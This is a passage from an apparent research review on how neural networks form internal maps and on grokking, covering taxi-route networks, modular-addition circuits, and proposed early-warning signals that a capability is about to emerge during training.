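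Their causal test was a kind of teleportation. They chose two intersections, *X* and *T*, that were each one move from the destination but required different moves to reach it. With the taxi at *X*, they changed the activation vector *h* at layer 11:

*h*′ = *h* + 1.5*u*_T − 1.5*u*_X

If the network uses these features to locate the taxi, it should now choose the move that would be right from *T*. It did so in 93.0 percent of 200 test scenes, compared with none without the edit and 8.0 percent when the researchers used the features of random intersections.

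The network also has what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a representation of the direction from the taxi to its destination. When they removed it, over 99 percent of moves stayed legal, but the share of rides that reached a destination 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94 to 23 percent. Making legal moves and heading toward the destination therefore depend on partly separate mechanisms.

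### How an accurate map produces bad routes

The network stores its intersections in superposition, with more features than independent directions to put them in. More than 4,500 intersection features share a space in which 244 dimensions hold 90 percent of the variance, so the features overlap. The average angle between a feature and its nearest neighbour is only 48 degrees.

Overlap makes it easier to mistake one intersection for another. Suppose the network writes the true position with strength *s*, and another intersection's feature lies at an angle *θ* to it. The other feature then registers *s* cos *θ* even with no noise, which leaves a margin of

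*s*(1 − cos *θ*).

In the mild slips that Beckmann and colleagues recorded, the median strength was 360 and the median cosine was 0.65, which gives a margin of roughly 126. The noise along a typical intersection direction was about 56. With thousands of intersections, the noise along one of their directions will occasionally exceed the margin, and a weaker position signal makes this more likely.

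Most slips do no harm, because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar features. If the network confuses two such intersections, its next move will still be legal, and it can recover its position from its record of earlier positions. The harmful slips happened mostly in situations rare in training. In Vafa and colleagues' map test, the origin and destination were typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training. States at least 60 moves into a ride and at least 20 from the destination made up 5.4 percent of the test but accounted for 57.4 percent of the rides that left the street network.

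Similar failures explain much of the poor compression score. Beckmann and colleagues examined 94 pairs of routes that failed the test, and in every pair the network had located the taxi correctly at the end of both routes. It lost track of the position later, during the long continuations. When they kept adding the correct position signal during the ride, the share of rides that stayed on the streets rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent, and the compression score rose from 0.524 to 0.691. This is not a practical repair, because the experimenters had to supply the true position, and many of the compression failures remained. But it shows that the network can use its map more reliably when it has the correct position.

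The random-walk network was unreliable, as Vafa and colleagues said, but they were wrong to infer that its map was incoherent. That conclusion holds up better for the two networks trained on shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues could decode only 12.7 percent of intersections with at least 90 percent accuracy in one network and 17.1 percent in the other. Yet 97 percent of the first network's routes were the true shortest path. A developer who waited for an accurate map before testing for route planning would have missed this ability.

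The decoding method also matters. In a separate test on that network, a trained probe identified the position with 92.3 percent accuracy, compared with 53.9 percent for the averaged features. But teleportation worked better with the averaged features, at 35.5 percent compared with 20.5 percent for the probe.

A smaller experiment also suggests that the kind of route matters. Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, trained networks on 4-by-4 grids with new cell names each time. The one trained on random walks formed a clear coordinate map, while those trained to find shortest paths kept relying on the listed directions. The researchers describe a "sharp phase transition" across the layers of the random-walk network. Erasing the earlier direction tokens in the early layers ruined its answers on longer loops, but erasing them from layer 8 onwards made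 no difference. This shows where a finished network completes its map, but not when the map formed in training.

### How the taxi map formed during training

Beckmann and colleagues also trained a narrower network on random walks for 300,000 steps and applied their tests at 12 checkpoints. Their results are the most detailed record of a map forming among the studies discussed so far, although they come from a single run. These are nine of the checkpoints:

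| Step | Full set of legal moves correct | Error in goal direction | Intersections decoded with at least 90% accuracy | Next intersection decoded | Long test rides that stay on the streets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.5% | 77.7° | 0.4% | 1.6% | 1.8% |
| 700 | 38.6% | 32.9° | 3.8% | 12.3% | 2.9% |
| 1,500 | 86.8% | 24.6° | 8.8% | 20.5% | 3.3% |
| 3,000 | 98.0% | 20.5° | 21.8% | 34.4% | not measured |
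| 5,000 | 99.3% | 20.3° | 40.4% | 46.2% | not measured |
| 10,000 | 99.4% | 19.4° | 71.1% | 59.4% | 48.5% |
| 30,000 | 99.3% | 18.6° | 95.1% | 72.4% | not measured |
| 45,000 | 99.4% | 19.1° | 97.6% | 74.9% | 87.0% |
| 300,000 | 98.8% | 18.3° | 99.6% | 82.6% | 95.0% |

The network learned legal moves and goal direction first. By step 3,000 both were close to their final values, but the researchers could reliably decode only about a fifth of the intersections. They suggest that the network first grouped intersections with the same legal moves, then learned to distinguish the members of each group. The geometry fits this account. At step 3,000, 96.4 percent of intersection features were closest to the average of their own group. The typical angle between nearest neighbours grew from 29 degrees at that step to 46 degrees by the end of training.

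The decoding measure rose smoothly along an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid). Most of the rise, from 8.8 to 95.1 percent, took 28,500 steps, less than a tenth of the run. This was fast compared with the long period afterwards, but no long plateau came before it. The onset also depends heavily on the accuracy required to count an intersection as decoded. If the requirement is 90 percent, half of the intersections meet it between steps 5,000 and 10,000. If it is 50 percent, half meet it between steps 1,500 and 3,000.

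Decoding closely tracked performance on the long rides, but it is unclear which rose first. Beckmann and colleagues measured those rides at steps 1,500 and 10,000 but not in between, when both curves rose steeply. The share of legal moves clearly rose earlier. An alarm set at 80 percent legal moves would have gone off by step 1,500, at least 8,500 steps before half of the long rides stayed on the streets. However, that threshold was chosen after seeing the curve. The researchers also used the finished network to choose which layers to measure, which a developer could not do in the middle of a run.

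The goal compass would be a poor alarm for localisation. The two networks trained on shortest routes had working compasses, with errors of 25.8 and 23.2 degrees, but never learned to represent most intersections reliably. An alarm triggered by errors below 30 degrees would have been false in both. The legal-move measure looks better, since those networks finished at only 18.1 and 22.3 percent. But Howe requires five such runs, and these two differ from the random-walk run in their data. No one prevented a network from learning legal moves to see whether localisation would then fail, so the order in which the abilities appeared is not enough to establish legal moves as a precursor.

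Some of the other measures were misleading. The compression score was 0.404 at step 200, when fewer than 2 percent of long rides stayed on the streets, because the network can predict the same wrong continuations after two different routes. The score then fell to zero before rising to 0.484. Another test injected an intersection feature and checked whether the next intersection's feature grew. Its score fell from 59.3 to 32.2 percent between steps 30,000 and 300,000, even though the street probes kept improving. Beckmann and colleagues suspect that the network came to rely more on its record of past positions, which the test mostly removed.

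### The coordinates of real places

The best-known claim about maps in language models comes from Gurnee and Tegmark. In 2023, they fitted linear probes to the activations that place names produce in models such as Llama-2 and recovered the places' latitudes and longitudes. Barenholtz's comparison with static word vectors has since weakened the claim.

*Position* (2024) makes a related objection with an untrained network. The network received noisy coordinates as input, on the assumption that a language model's training text contains coordinates directly or indirectly, and a linear probe on its last layer produced a map. This shows that a probe can recover geography already in the input, but not that an untrained language model would yield a map from place names alone. The taxi network offers a more direct comparison. A linear readout of its intersection features explained 98.8 percent of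 the variance in latitude, compared with 53.4 percent in a network with random parameters.

Most later studies have compared models or layers instead of training steps, so they cannot show when a map first forms during training. *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* (2024) fitted probes to models of many sizes, using Gurnee and Tegmark's place names. *More than Correlation* (2023) found that a probe's error levelled off around layer 12 of 24 in the language model DeBERTa-v2. In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026), location became more precise in later layers of models tuned to give coordinates.

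Public checkpoints of the OLMo-2 and Pythia models could be used for such a test. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) used them and found three phases in the geometry of the models' activations. Its measures summarise how activations spread across dimensions and do not involve geography. A researcher could fit the place-name probes to the same checkpoints, with word vectors as the baseline, and see whether accuracy within countries rises at a different point in training from accuracy between countries.

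### Maps that form within a prompt

A language model can also form a map after training, while reading a prompt with its parameters fixed. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed unrelated words such as "apple" and "bird" on an invisible grid. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a long random walk over the grid, written as a list of words, and measured how much probability it gave to valid next words. With enough context, the model's internal vectors for the words took on the shape of the grid.

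To follow this process, the researchers used the Dirichlet energy, which is small when words that are neighbours on the grid have similar vectors:

*E* = Σ *A*ᵢⱼ ‖*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ‖²

Here *h*ᵢ is the average vector for word *i* over the last 50 words, and *A*ᵢⱼ is 1 if words *i* and *j* are neighbours and 0 otherwise. Energy could also fall if all the vectors became identical. To rule this out, the researchers standardised the vectors and got similar but noisier results.

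The energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. A warning must come before the change, as this minimum did, but the minimum would be hard to use as one. An observer can recognise it only after the energy has stopped falling, and computing the energy requires knowing the grid in advance. Monitoring only the training run would also miss the change, because it happens when someone supplies the prompt.

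Park and colleagues compare the change to a second-order phase transition. Accuracy rose slowly and then more steeply, and the turning point came later for larger grids, following a power law. They suggest the model may be connecting fragments of the grid, as in percolation, where a large connected cluster appears once there are enough links. They call this analogy loose because their grids were small.

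There is also a reason to be careful about the turning point itself. The researchers located it by fitting two straight lines on a logarithmic axis of context length, which can exaggerate a bend. They did rule out a simple form of copying. If the model only needed to have seen a word once in order to repeat its neighbours, its expected accuracy after *l* words on a grid of *n* words would be

1 − ((*n* − 1)/*n*)ˡ.

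For 25 words, this gives 87 percent after 50 words of context. The model's accuracy followed a different curve.

It is doubtful that the model can use such a map for anything else. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, reproduced the effect in four open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. The models usually predicted a valid next word when they only had to continue a walk in their own response. They struggled when the walk was in the user's message and a few formatting tokens came before the answer. The internal map was just as good in both cases, so its quality did not explain the difference. Lepori and colleagues call such representations "inert".

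They then gave the models a few examples of a rule, such as "move two cells down", and asked them to apply it to a new word. The best results were about 40 percent on a 4-by-4 grid. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates, some models exceeded 75 percent, so the rule was not the main obstacle. The map was also less clear in the vectors for the example words than in those for the walk. Longer walks did not help. A detector based on the geometry of the walk would therefore have signaled an ability that did not emerge.

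Models that write out their reasoning before answering did somewhat better. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, leading models in 2025, could sometimes apply the rules when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Lepori and colleagues tested two Gemini models with explicit coordinates, and both made almost no errors. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, these two often recognised that it was a grid, although the scoring did not check whether they had placed the words correctly.

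## Grokking in networks that learn modular addition

The taxi network's map grew smoothly, with no long plateau first. In small networks that learn arithmetic, accuracy on unseen examples can instead stay near chance for thousands of steps after the network has fitted the training examples, then climb to almost 100 percent. Researchers call this late rise grokking. They have also worked out what one such network computes, so they could go back through its training and watch the computation form.

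### A late rise in accuracy

*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) trained small transformers to fill in tables, each giving the result of one operation for every pair of inputs. Many of the operations were modular, which means only the remainder after division by a fixed number *p* counts, as with hours on a clock (9 + 5 = 2 modulo 12). The network received each number as an abstract symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 8 comes after 7. The researchers trained the network on a random share of the entries and tested it on the rest.

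The best-known run in "Grokking: Generalization Beyond Overfitting on Small Algorithmic Datasets" trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97. Training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps. Test accuracy barely improved until about step 100,000 and was close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. The delay is more remarkable than the speed of the rise, which took up most of the run and looks abrupt only on a logarithmic axis.

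The delay depends heavily on the amount of training data. Power and colleagues trained networks on 25 to 30 percent of a table of permutations of five objects and found that removing 1 percent of the training data lengthened the median delay by 40 to 50 percent. With much larger shares, training and test accuracy rose nearly together. Weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step, more than halved the data needed compared with most other changes to training. Networks trained on one operation, *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, never generalised within the allotted steps, even with 95 percent of the table.

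### Addition on circles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that had learned addition modulo 113. They had trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. Each epoch was a single step on all the training pairs, and the network generalised after around 10,000 epochs.

The network turns addition into rotation. It picks a few frequencies *k*, and for each one it places the number *a* on a circle at the angle 2π*ka*/*p*, by storing the sine and cosine of that angle. It does the same for *b*. Writing *w* for 2π*k*/*p*, the middle of the network then combines the two positions with the identities

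cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*).

This gives the position of the sum on the circle. Going once round changes nothing, so the remainder takes care of itself. For every candidate answer *c*, the last part of the network rotates back by *c* and computes a score:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*).

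The score is 1 when *c* equals *a* + *b* up to a multiple of *p*, and lower otherwise. The network adds the scores from its frequencies and answers with the *c* that has the highest total.

For *p* = 7, *a* = 3 and *b* = 5, the sum *a* + *b* is 8, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. The score for each *c* is cos(2π*k*(8 − *c*)/7).

| Candidate *c* | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | Total |
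|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| **1** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **3.00** |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |

With only one frequency, *c* = 1 would score highest, but only by 0.38. When *p* = 113, that lead shrinks to about 0.0015, because the nearest wrong answer is at almost the same point on the circle as the right one. Several frequencies help because answers that are neighbours on one circle are usually far apart on another. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If these had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer about 2.6.

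The evidence that the network works this way is unusually good. Sums of these cosines account for 95 percent of the variance in its output scores, and replacing the scores with the fitted sums lowered the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

The circles model the cycle of remainders, a structure behind the data that the abstract symbols do not reveal. The network uses positions on these circles, and researchers can decode them. But this world model is more limited than one of a board or a street map, because it has no state that changes from move to move and the quantity it tracks is the answer itself. In the terms of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, the position of the sum is learned, because a linear function cannot compute it from the two input symbols, but not emergent, because a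 linear function can compute it from the output.

### What moved while test accuracy was flat

After Nanda and colleagues worked out the circuit, they designed two measures to track it through training. Both begin by splitting the network's output scores into waves that depend on *a* and *b*.

Restricted loss is the loss after deleting every wave except a constant and those for *a* + *b* at the five key frequencies. It falls when the addition circuit can solve the task alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples after deleting only the key frequencies. Memorised answers should survive this deletion because they should be spread over many frequencies. Excluded loss therefore stays low while the network relies on memory and rises as the network comes to rely on the circuit.

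| Period | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

Over 8,000 epochs, the network replaced one way of answering the training questions with another, but the ordinary loss curves showed almost no sign of the change. Test loss dropped only during the cleanup phase, when weight decay removed the memorised answers, which were now redundant.

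A simple model shows why the new circuit can grow for so long without improving accuracy. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) treated the network's output as the sum of two parts. The first favours the right answer on every example, while the second favours the right answer on training examples but gives confident wrong answers on unseen ones. The network is right on an unseen example only if the first part outweighs the second, so its answer stays wrong while the ratio of the first to the second rises from, say, 0.1 to 0.9, and becomes right once the ratio passes 1. Accuracy jumps if most unseen examples pass that point at about the same time.

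A sudden change in behaviour can therefore come from gradual change inside the network. This is encouraging for early warning, because the gradual change can be measurable before the behaviour changes.

### Hidden progress without memorisation

A plateau similar to the one in grokking can occur without memorised answers hiding the circuit. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) reports one in networks that had nothing to memorise, because every batch contained new examples. Each input was a string of *n* values, either +1 or −1, and the label was the product of a few of them. The network had to learn which values determined the label.

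In this problem, called sparse parity, finding only some of the relevant positions doesn't improve accuracy. If the label depends on three positions, a guess that uses two of them and one wrong position is right exactly half the time, as is any other wrong guess. With 50 positions there are 19,600 possible triples. For almost all the networks tested, the error stayed flat for a long time and then fell quickly.

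Barak and colleagues showed that the gradient is slightly larger for the relevant positions, so training keeps strengthening them from the start. If the optimiser were instead searching at random, some runs should have succeeded early by luck. None did in a million trials, and the time to success depended mostly on the network's initial parameters, not on the random order of the examples.

They worked this out exactly for a simplified network that divides the positions into groups, computes a weighted sum for each group and multiplies the sums. Each group contains one relevant position. With three groups and every weight starting at 1, a relevant weight *v* obeys

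d*v*/d*t* = *v*², which gives *v* = 1/(1 − *t*),

while the irrelevant weights stay at 1. Accuracy depends on how *v* compares with the combined noise from the irrelevant positions. For groups of 10,000 positions that noise is about 100, and the equations give roughly the following:

| Share of training time | Relevant weight *v* | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 50.0% |
| 90% | 10 | 50.03% |
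| 99% | 100 | 66% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 100% |

After 90 percent of the run, the relevant weight has grown tenfold but accuracy has hardly changed. The weight grows faster toward the end, so a straight line drawn through the early values of *v* would place the onset much too late.

For ordinary networks, Barak and colleagues tracked the furthest that any weight had moved from its starting value:

*ρ*(*t*) = max*ᵢ* |*wᵢ*(*t*) − *wᵢ*(0)|.

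Computing this measure doesn't require knowing which positions are relevant. During the plateau, it grew in a way that was clearly different from random drift, and it separated runs that were learning the parity from runs trained on noise. That comparison resembles a test for false alarms, but the researchers did not set a threshold or try to predict when the error would fall. They chose the measure because their theory of parity suggested it, and there is no reason to expect it to be informative for an arbitrary capability.

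### Measures that need the finished circuit

A more serious limitation of the modular-addition measures is that they require analysing the fully trained network first. Nanda and colleagues could compute restricted and excluded loss at epoch 2,000 only because they already knew from that analysis that the network would use sines and cosines, and at which five frequencies. A network trained from a different random start may use other frequencies, so a list from one run can't simply be reused in the next. Barez and colleagues say that researchers usually derive a progress measure this way, from the completed mechanism, and then apply it to earlier checkpoints.

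The 8,000 epochs between the start of circuit formation and the start of cleanup are therefore not a lead time in Howe's sense. No one set an alarm in advance, and a developer watching a first run would have had no excluded loss to base one on. Nanda and colleagues say they lack a general notion of criticality that would let them predict when the change will happen.

They also tried the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, to track how far the network's weights are concentrated in a few frequencies. A developer could use it without knowing which frequencies those are, but would still have to know that frequencies matter. It rose sharply only during cleanup, as test loss dropped, so in this run the less specific measure would have given little or no warning. Researchers have since proposed other signals that might predict grokking, which the next section examines.

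Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking*, trained a much larger network, a 48-layer transformer, on arithmetic modulo 97 and plotted its internal vectors for the numbers. The vectors formed a disordered cloud at step 1,000 and a ring by step 10,000. Zhang and colleagues conclude that generalisation arrives in a discontinuous leap, but they checked only steps 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, which are too far apart to rule out gradual growth. They do show that the circular structure is not confined to very small networks.

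### Why the network takes so long

Observing the circuit grow does not explain why the network memorises first, or why it then takes so long to generalise. Researchers have proposed several explanations, which differ in what they imply a developer should monitor.

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, put the weight norm at the centre. This is the overall size of the parameters, the square root of the sum of their squares. They argue that good solutions lie near a particular norm *w*_c, while solutions that merely fit the training data exist at every larger norm. A network that starts out too large finds a memorising solution nearby and then drifts inward as weight decay shrinks it. If weight decay has strength *γ* and the norm starts at *w*₀, the wait is about

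*t* ≈ ln(*w*₀/*w*_c) / *γ*,

so halving the weight decay doubles it. In a small test problem, the time to generalise did scale this way, while the time to fit the training data did not change. Liu and colleagues also produced grokking on handwritten digits by cutting the training set to 1,000 images and enlarging the initial weights. In the other direction, they nearly eliminated it on an arithmetic task by holding the norm at a small value.

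Varma and colleagues instead compare the two circuits by efficiency, meaning how large the output scores are for a given parameter size. A memorising circuit becomes less efficient as the training set grows because it has to store each new example, while the efficiency of a general circuit, which computes the answer, doesn't depend on the number of examples. Above a critical training set size, the general circuit is more efficient, and weight decay gradually shifts the network toward it. The delay occurs because the network learns the general circuit more slowly.

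This account made untested predictions, including that a network that has already grokked should lose its ability to generalize if it is trained further on too small a subset of the data. Varma and colleagues took networks with 100 percent test accuracy on addition modulo 113 and continued training them on smaller and smaller subsets. Below a threshold subset size, final test accuracy collapsed almost to zero, which they call "ungrokking". As they had predicted, the threshold was the same for different strengths of weight decay. A capability that a developer has already detected can therefore disappear if the training data change.

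Near the critical size, the two circuits should be evenly matched. Of 200 runs in that region, at least six ended with only partial accuracy on unseen examples, and others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully. In the runs that eventually generalised after this delay, the choice of accuracy threshold could move the measured onset by millions of epochs.

The third explanation is that the network first fits the training data with its internal representations almost unchanged, much as a linear model would, and only later reorganises them into features suited to the task. Theorists call these the lazy and rich regimes. According to *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), Lyu and colleagues proved that a sharp transition of this kind occurs in a certain class of networks if the initial weights are large and the weight decay is small.

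Grokking could also be a first-order transition, with memorising and generalising as separate valleys. The delay would then be the time the network takes to leave the first valley after the second becomes lower. Varma and colleagues found that final accuracy collapsed abruptly as they shrank the training set. This looks like such a switch, but a jump as the amount of data changes does not imply a jump from one training step to the next. Excluded loss also changes gradually, which fits poorly with the simplest version of this account, in which nothing changes until the network crosses to the second valley.

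### What recent work has settled

Weight decay is not necessary for grokking. Power and colleagues' best-known run used none, although Nanda and colleagues' networks failed to grok without regularisation. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) notes that Gromov observed grokking on modular arithmetic without any regularisation in 2023. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) describes an experiment by Kumar and colleagues in which a network grokked modular addition without weight decay while its weight norm increased, the opposite of what the norm account suggests. Other pressures toward simple solutions can also replace weight decay. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) cites 2025 work that produced the delay with penalties favouring sparse or low-rank weights.

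*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) explains how this can happen in a model simple enough to solve. One input feature determines the label but is very faint, and hundreds of others are pure noise. The network quickly uses the noise to fit most of the training labels, then slowly learns the faint feature. The faintness alone produces the delay. Too much weight decay stops the network from learning the feature at all. With 400 examples, 360 noise features and a signal of strength 0.01, a weight decay of 0.001 was enough to prevent grokking.

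The role of the weight norm is clearer than it was in 2025, when *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* still described its causal link to delayed generalisation as unclear. Perhaps the norm falls because the network has found an efficient circuit, rather than the fall helping the network find one. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tested this by intervening on the norm. Without intervention, their networks grokked at almost the same norm whatever the learning rate or the share of data used for training. For addition modulo 59, this norm stayed between 54.8 and 56.4 as the training share rose from 30 to 65 percent. The researchers then rescaled the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple *ρ* of its usual value at grokking.

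The networks grokked at every norm at which the researchers held them, so there is no critical norm that a network has to reach. But the time it took grew as

*T* ∝ e^(*αρ*), with *α* ≈ 7.5,

which means that holding the norm a tenth higher roughly doubled the wait. Rescaling the weights only once made little difference, because the norm soon returned to its usual course. At high norms some networks seemed never to grok, but Truong and colleagues attribute this to stopping too soon. That makes such a run a doubtful negative for measuring false alarms.

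The law changed when the network included a normalisation layer, which separates the size of the weights from the size of the output, and it only partly carried over to sparse parity. Transformers used as language models usually have such layers, so the total weight norm is probably not useful for timing transitions in them. Even in small networks, the norm may not be the best thing to monitor. In a comparison that matched the norms, *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026), related work from the same group, found evidence that a change in the network's representations was the more immediate signal.

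No single explanation of grokking is generally accepted. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) reports that a 2026 survey by Bertolotti and Cazzola found uneven support for the existing explanations across tasks, architectures and training settings. Some of the disagreement may arise because researchers use "grokking" for several different phenomena. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found the same late rise in test accuracy in linear regression, which has no internal features to reorganise and no competing circuits. A delayed rise in test accuracy is therefore not by itself evidence that a world model has formed.

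Circuit efficiency is the best-supported explanation of grokking in modular addition with weight decay, because it predicted effects that no one had seen. Truong and colleagues' results complement it by accounting for the timing. Varma and colleagues leave open why the general circuit develops more slowly, but they give a reason to expect less abrupt changes in larger systems. Modular addition has only two clusters of circuits: fast, inefficient ones that memorise and slow, efficient ones that generalise. A language model needs many circuits for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and so on, and these probably differ widely in how fast they form.

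## Attempts to predict grokking before it happens

Nanda and colleagues used restricted and excluded loss to show that a circuit was forming thousands of epochs before test accuracy rose, but they could compute these measures only after reverse-engineering the trained network. Several groups have since looked for signals that a developer could compute during a first run, without knowing which circuit the network will learn. Many of these signals change before test accuracy reaches its final level, but it is much less clear that they can distinguish networks that will grok from those that won't, or predict when grokking will happen.

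### Why there might be a warning at all

Some systems recover more and more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a transition. Physicists and ecologists call this critical slowing down. *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (2021) describes its two usual signs: the system's fluctuations grow, and successive measurements become more similar.

A simple model produces both. Suppose a noisy variable keeps a fraction *φ* of its last value and receives fresh noise *ε* at every step:

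*x*ₜ₊₁ = *φx*ₜ + *ε*ₜ.

If the noise has variance *σ*² and the variance *V* of the variable has settled, then *V* = *φ*²*V* + *σ*², which gives

*V* = *σ*²/(1 − *φ*²).

The correlation between neighbouring measurements is *φ* itself.

| *φ* | Steps until half of a disturbance is gone | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.33*σ*² |
| 0.9 | 7 | 5.3*σ*² |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50*σ*² |

In the earlier formula for a second-order transition, *r* is the curvature at the bottom of the valley. If a system moves down the slope in small steps of size *η*, a fraction *φ* = 1 − *ηr* of any small displacement remains after each step, so *φ* approaches 1 as *r* falls to zero. In a first-order transition, the old valley does not have to flatten, so *φ* and the fluctuations can stay the same until the system jumps.

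Some abrupt transitions have warning signs. A magnet responds increasingly strongly to a weak field as it nears its critical temperature, and Goltsev and Dorogovtsev (2026), in *Early warning signals for phase transitions in networks*, derive a similar rise for networks that lose nodes at random. This rise appears even before a "mixed-order" transition, in which a densely connected core collapses from a finite size to nothing.

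Other systems change without slowing down first. *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (Watson, 2019) shows that if the valley narrows, its sides steepen, and both variance and correlation fall before the switch. *Tipping Point Forecasting in Non-Stationary Dynamics on Function Spaces* (2023) tested the usual signs on a cloud-cover system and found no rising trend in correlation, and a rising trend in variance only for the cloud fraction.

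Predicting grokking also requires choosing what to measure, because test accuracy stays near chance during the plateau and its fluctuations carry little information. *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) uses the geometry of avalanches, or cascades of related changes in the gradient, as an order parameter for grokking. In *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, Hennick and Corlouer borrow the reduced density matrix, which quantum chemists use to summarise a large system by a few of its parts. They build one for pairs of data points and track its eigenvalues, which describe how its weight divides among independent patterns. They present it as a single measure that takes little compute and applies to many kinds of transition. To use either quantity as a warning, researchers would need to fix a threshold in advance and count how often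 networks that never grok cross it.

### Oscillations in the first 400 steps

In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) asked whether they could predict from the start of a training run if the network would grok. They trained two-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 with many combinations of weight decay and learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. In one run, the network fitted its training data within 300 steps but did not generalise until about step 7,000.

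They noticed that the training curves of networks that grokked often oscillated. To measure this, they took the training loss over the first 400 steps, filtered out its slow trend and computed the energy of the remainder *L*:

*E* = ∫ *L*(*t*)² d*t*.

The energy is large when the loss swings widely. Across the grid of settings, the pattern of energies resembled the pattern of validation accuracies at step 10,000.

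This could help someone abandon unpromising settings early, but it doesn't predict when a network will grok. The evidence is only that two maps look alike, with no alarm threshold or count of errors. Energy and final accuracy both depend on the learning rate and weight decay, which the developer already knows, so the oscillations may add little to a record of which settings worked before. A stricter test would fix the settings and vary only the seed, which determines the random initial weights. Some networks that had not generalised by step 10,000 might have done so later.

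### Swapping the order of two training steps

A signal from Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, depends on the loss landscape, the surface that gives the loss for every setting of the parameters. Take two batches of training examples, *A* and *B*. Train for one step on *A* and then one on *B*, return to the start, and repeat in the opposite order. Xu's commutator defect is the distance between the two end points, divided by the product of the step lengths:

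*D* = ‖*θ*_AB − *θ*_BA‖ / (‖*ηg*_A‖ ‖*ηg*_B‖).

*θ* is the parameters, *g* the gradient and *η* the step size. For small steps, the difference between the end points is approximately *η*²(*H*_B *g*_A − *H*_A *g*_B), where *H* is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the landscape's curvature. Without curvature, the order does not affect the end point and *D* is zero. The alarm requires no held-out data and goes off when *D* exceeds both 20 and ten times its median over the first three measurements.

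After earlier work on modular arithmetic, Xu tried the alarm on two other tasks. In SCAN, a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Xu trained transformers with 1.5 million parameters on 2,048 of the roughly 14,000 SCAN examples. In the Dyck task, a smaller transformer trained on only 50 strings of brackets outputs how deeply the brackets are nested at each point in a string.

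Of 13 SCAN runs, 12 grokked. In 11 of these the alarm came before grokking, by 800 to 112,000 steps, and in the other it never came. Xu fits the leads with

lead = 0.149 × *t*^1.18,

where *t* is the step at which the network groks. The fit explains 99 percent of the variance on logarithmic axes. Because the exponent is above 1, Xu concludes that slower runs give proportionally more warning, up to 97 percent of the run.

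The formula can't hold for long runs. If a run groks after about step 39,000, where 0.149 × *t*^0.18 = 1, the predicted lead is longer than the time from the start of training to grokking, which would put the alarm before the first training step. Xu's slowest run grokked at step 115,000. The formula gives a lead of about 139,600 steps for that run, compared with 112,000 in the experiment.

The close fit is also weak evidence that the defect predicts anything. All the SCAN alarms came between steps 700 and 3,000, while grokking came between steps 1,700 and 115,000. The lead is *t* minus the alarm step, so in most runs it nearly equals *t*, and plotting lead against *t* largely compares *t* with itself. A timer set to go off at step 1,000 in each of the same 11 runs, without measuring the network, would give an exponent of 1.21 and explain 98.5 percent of the variance.

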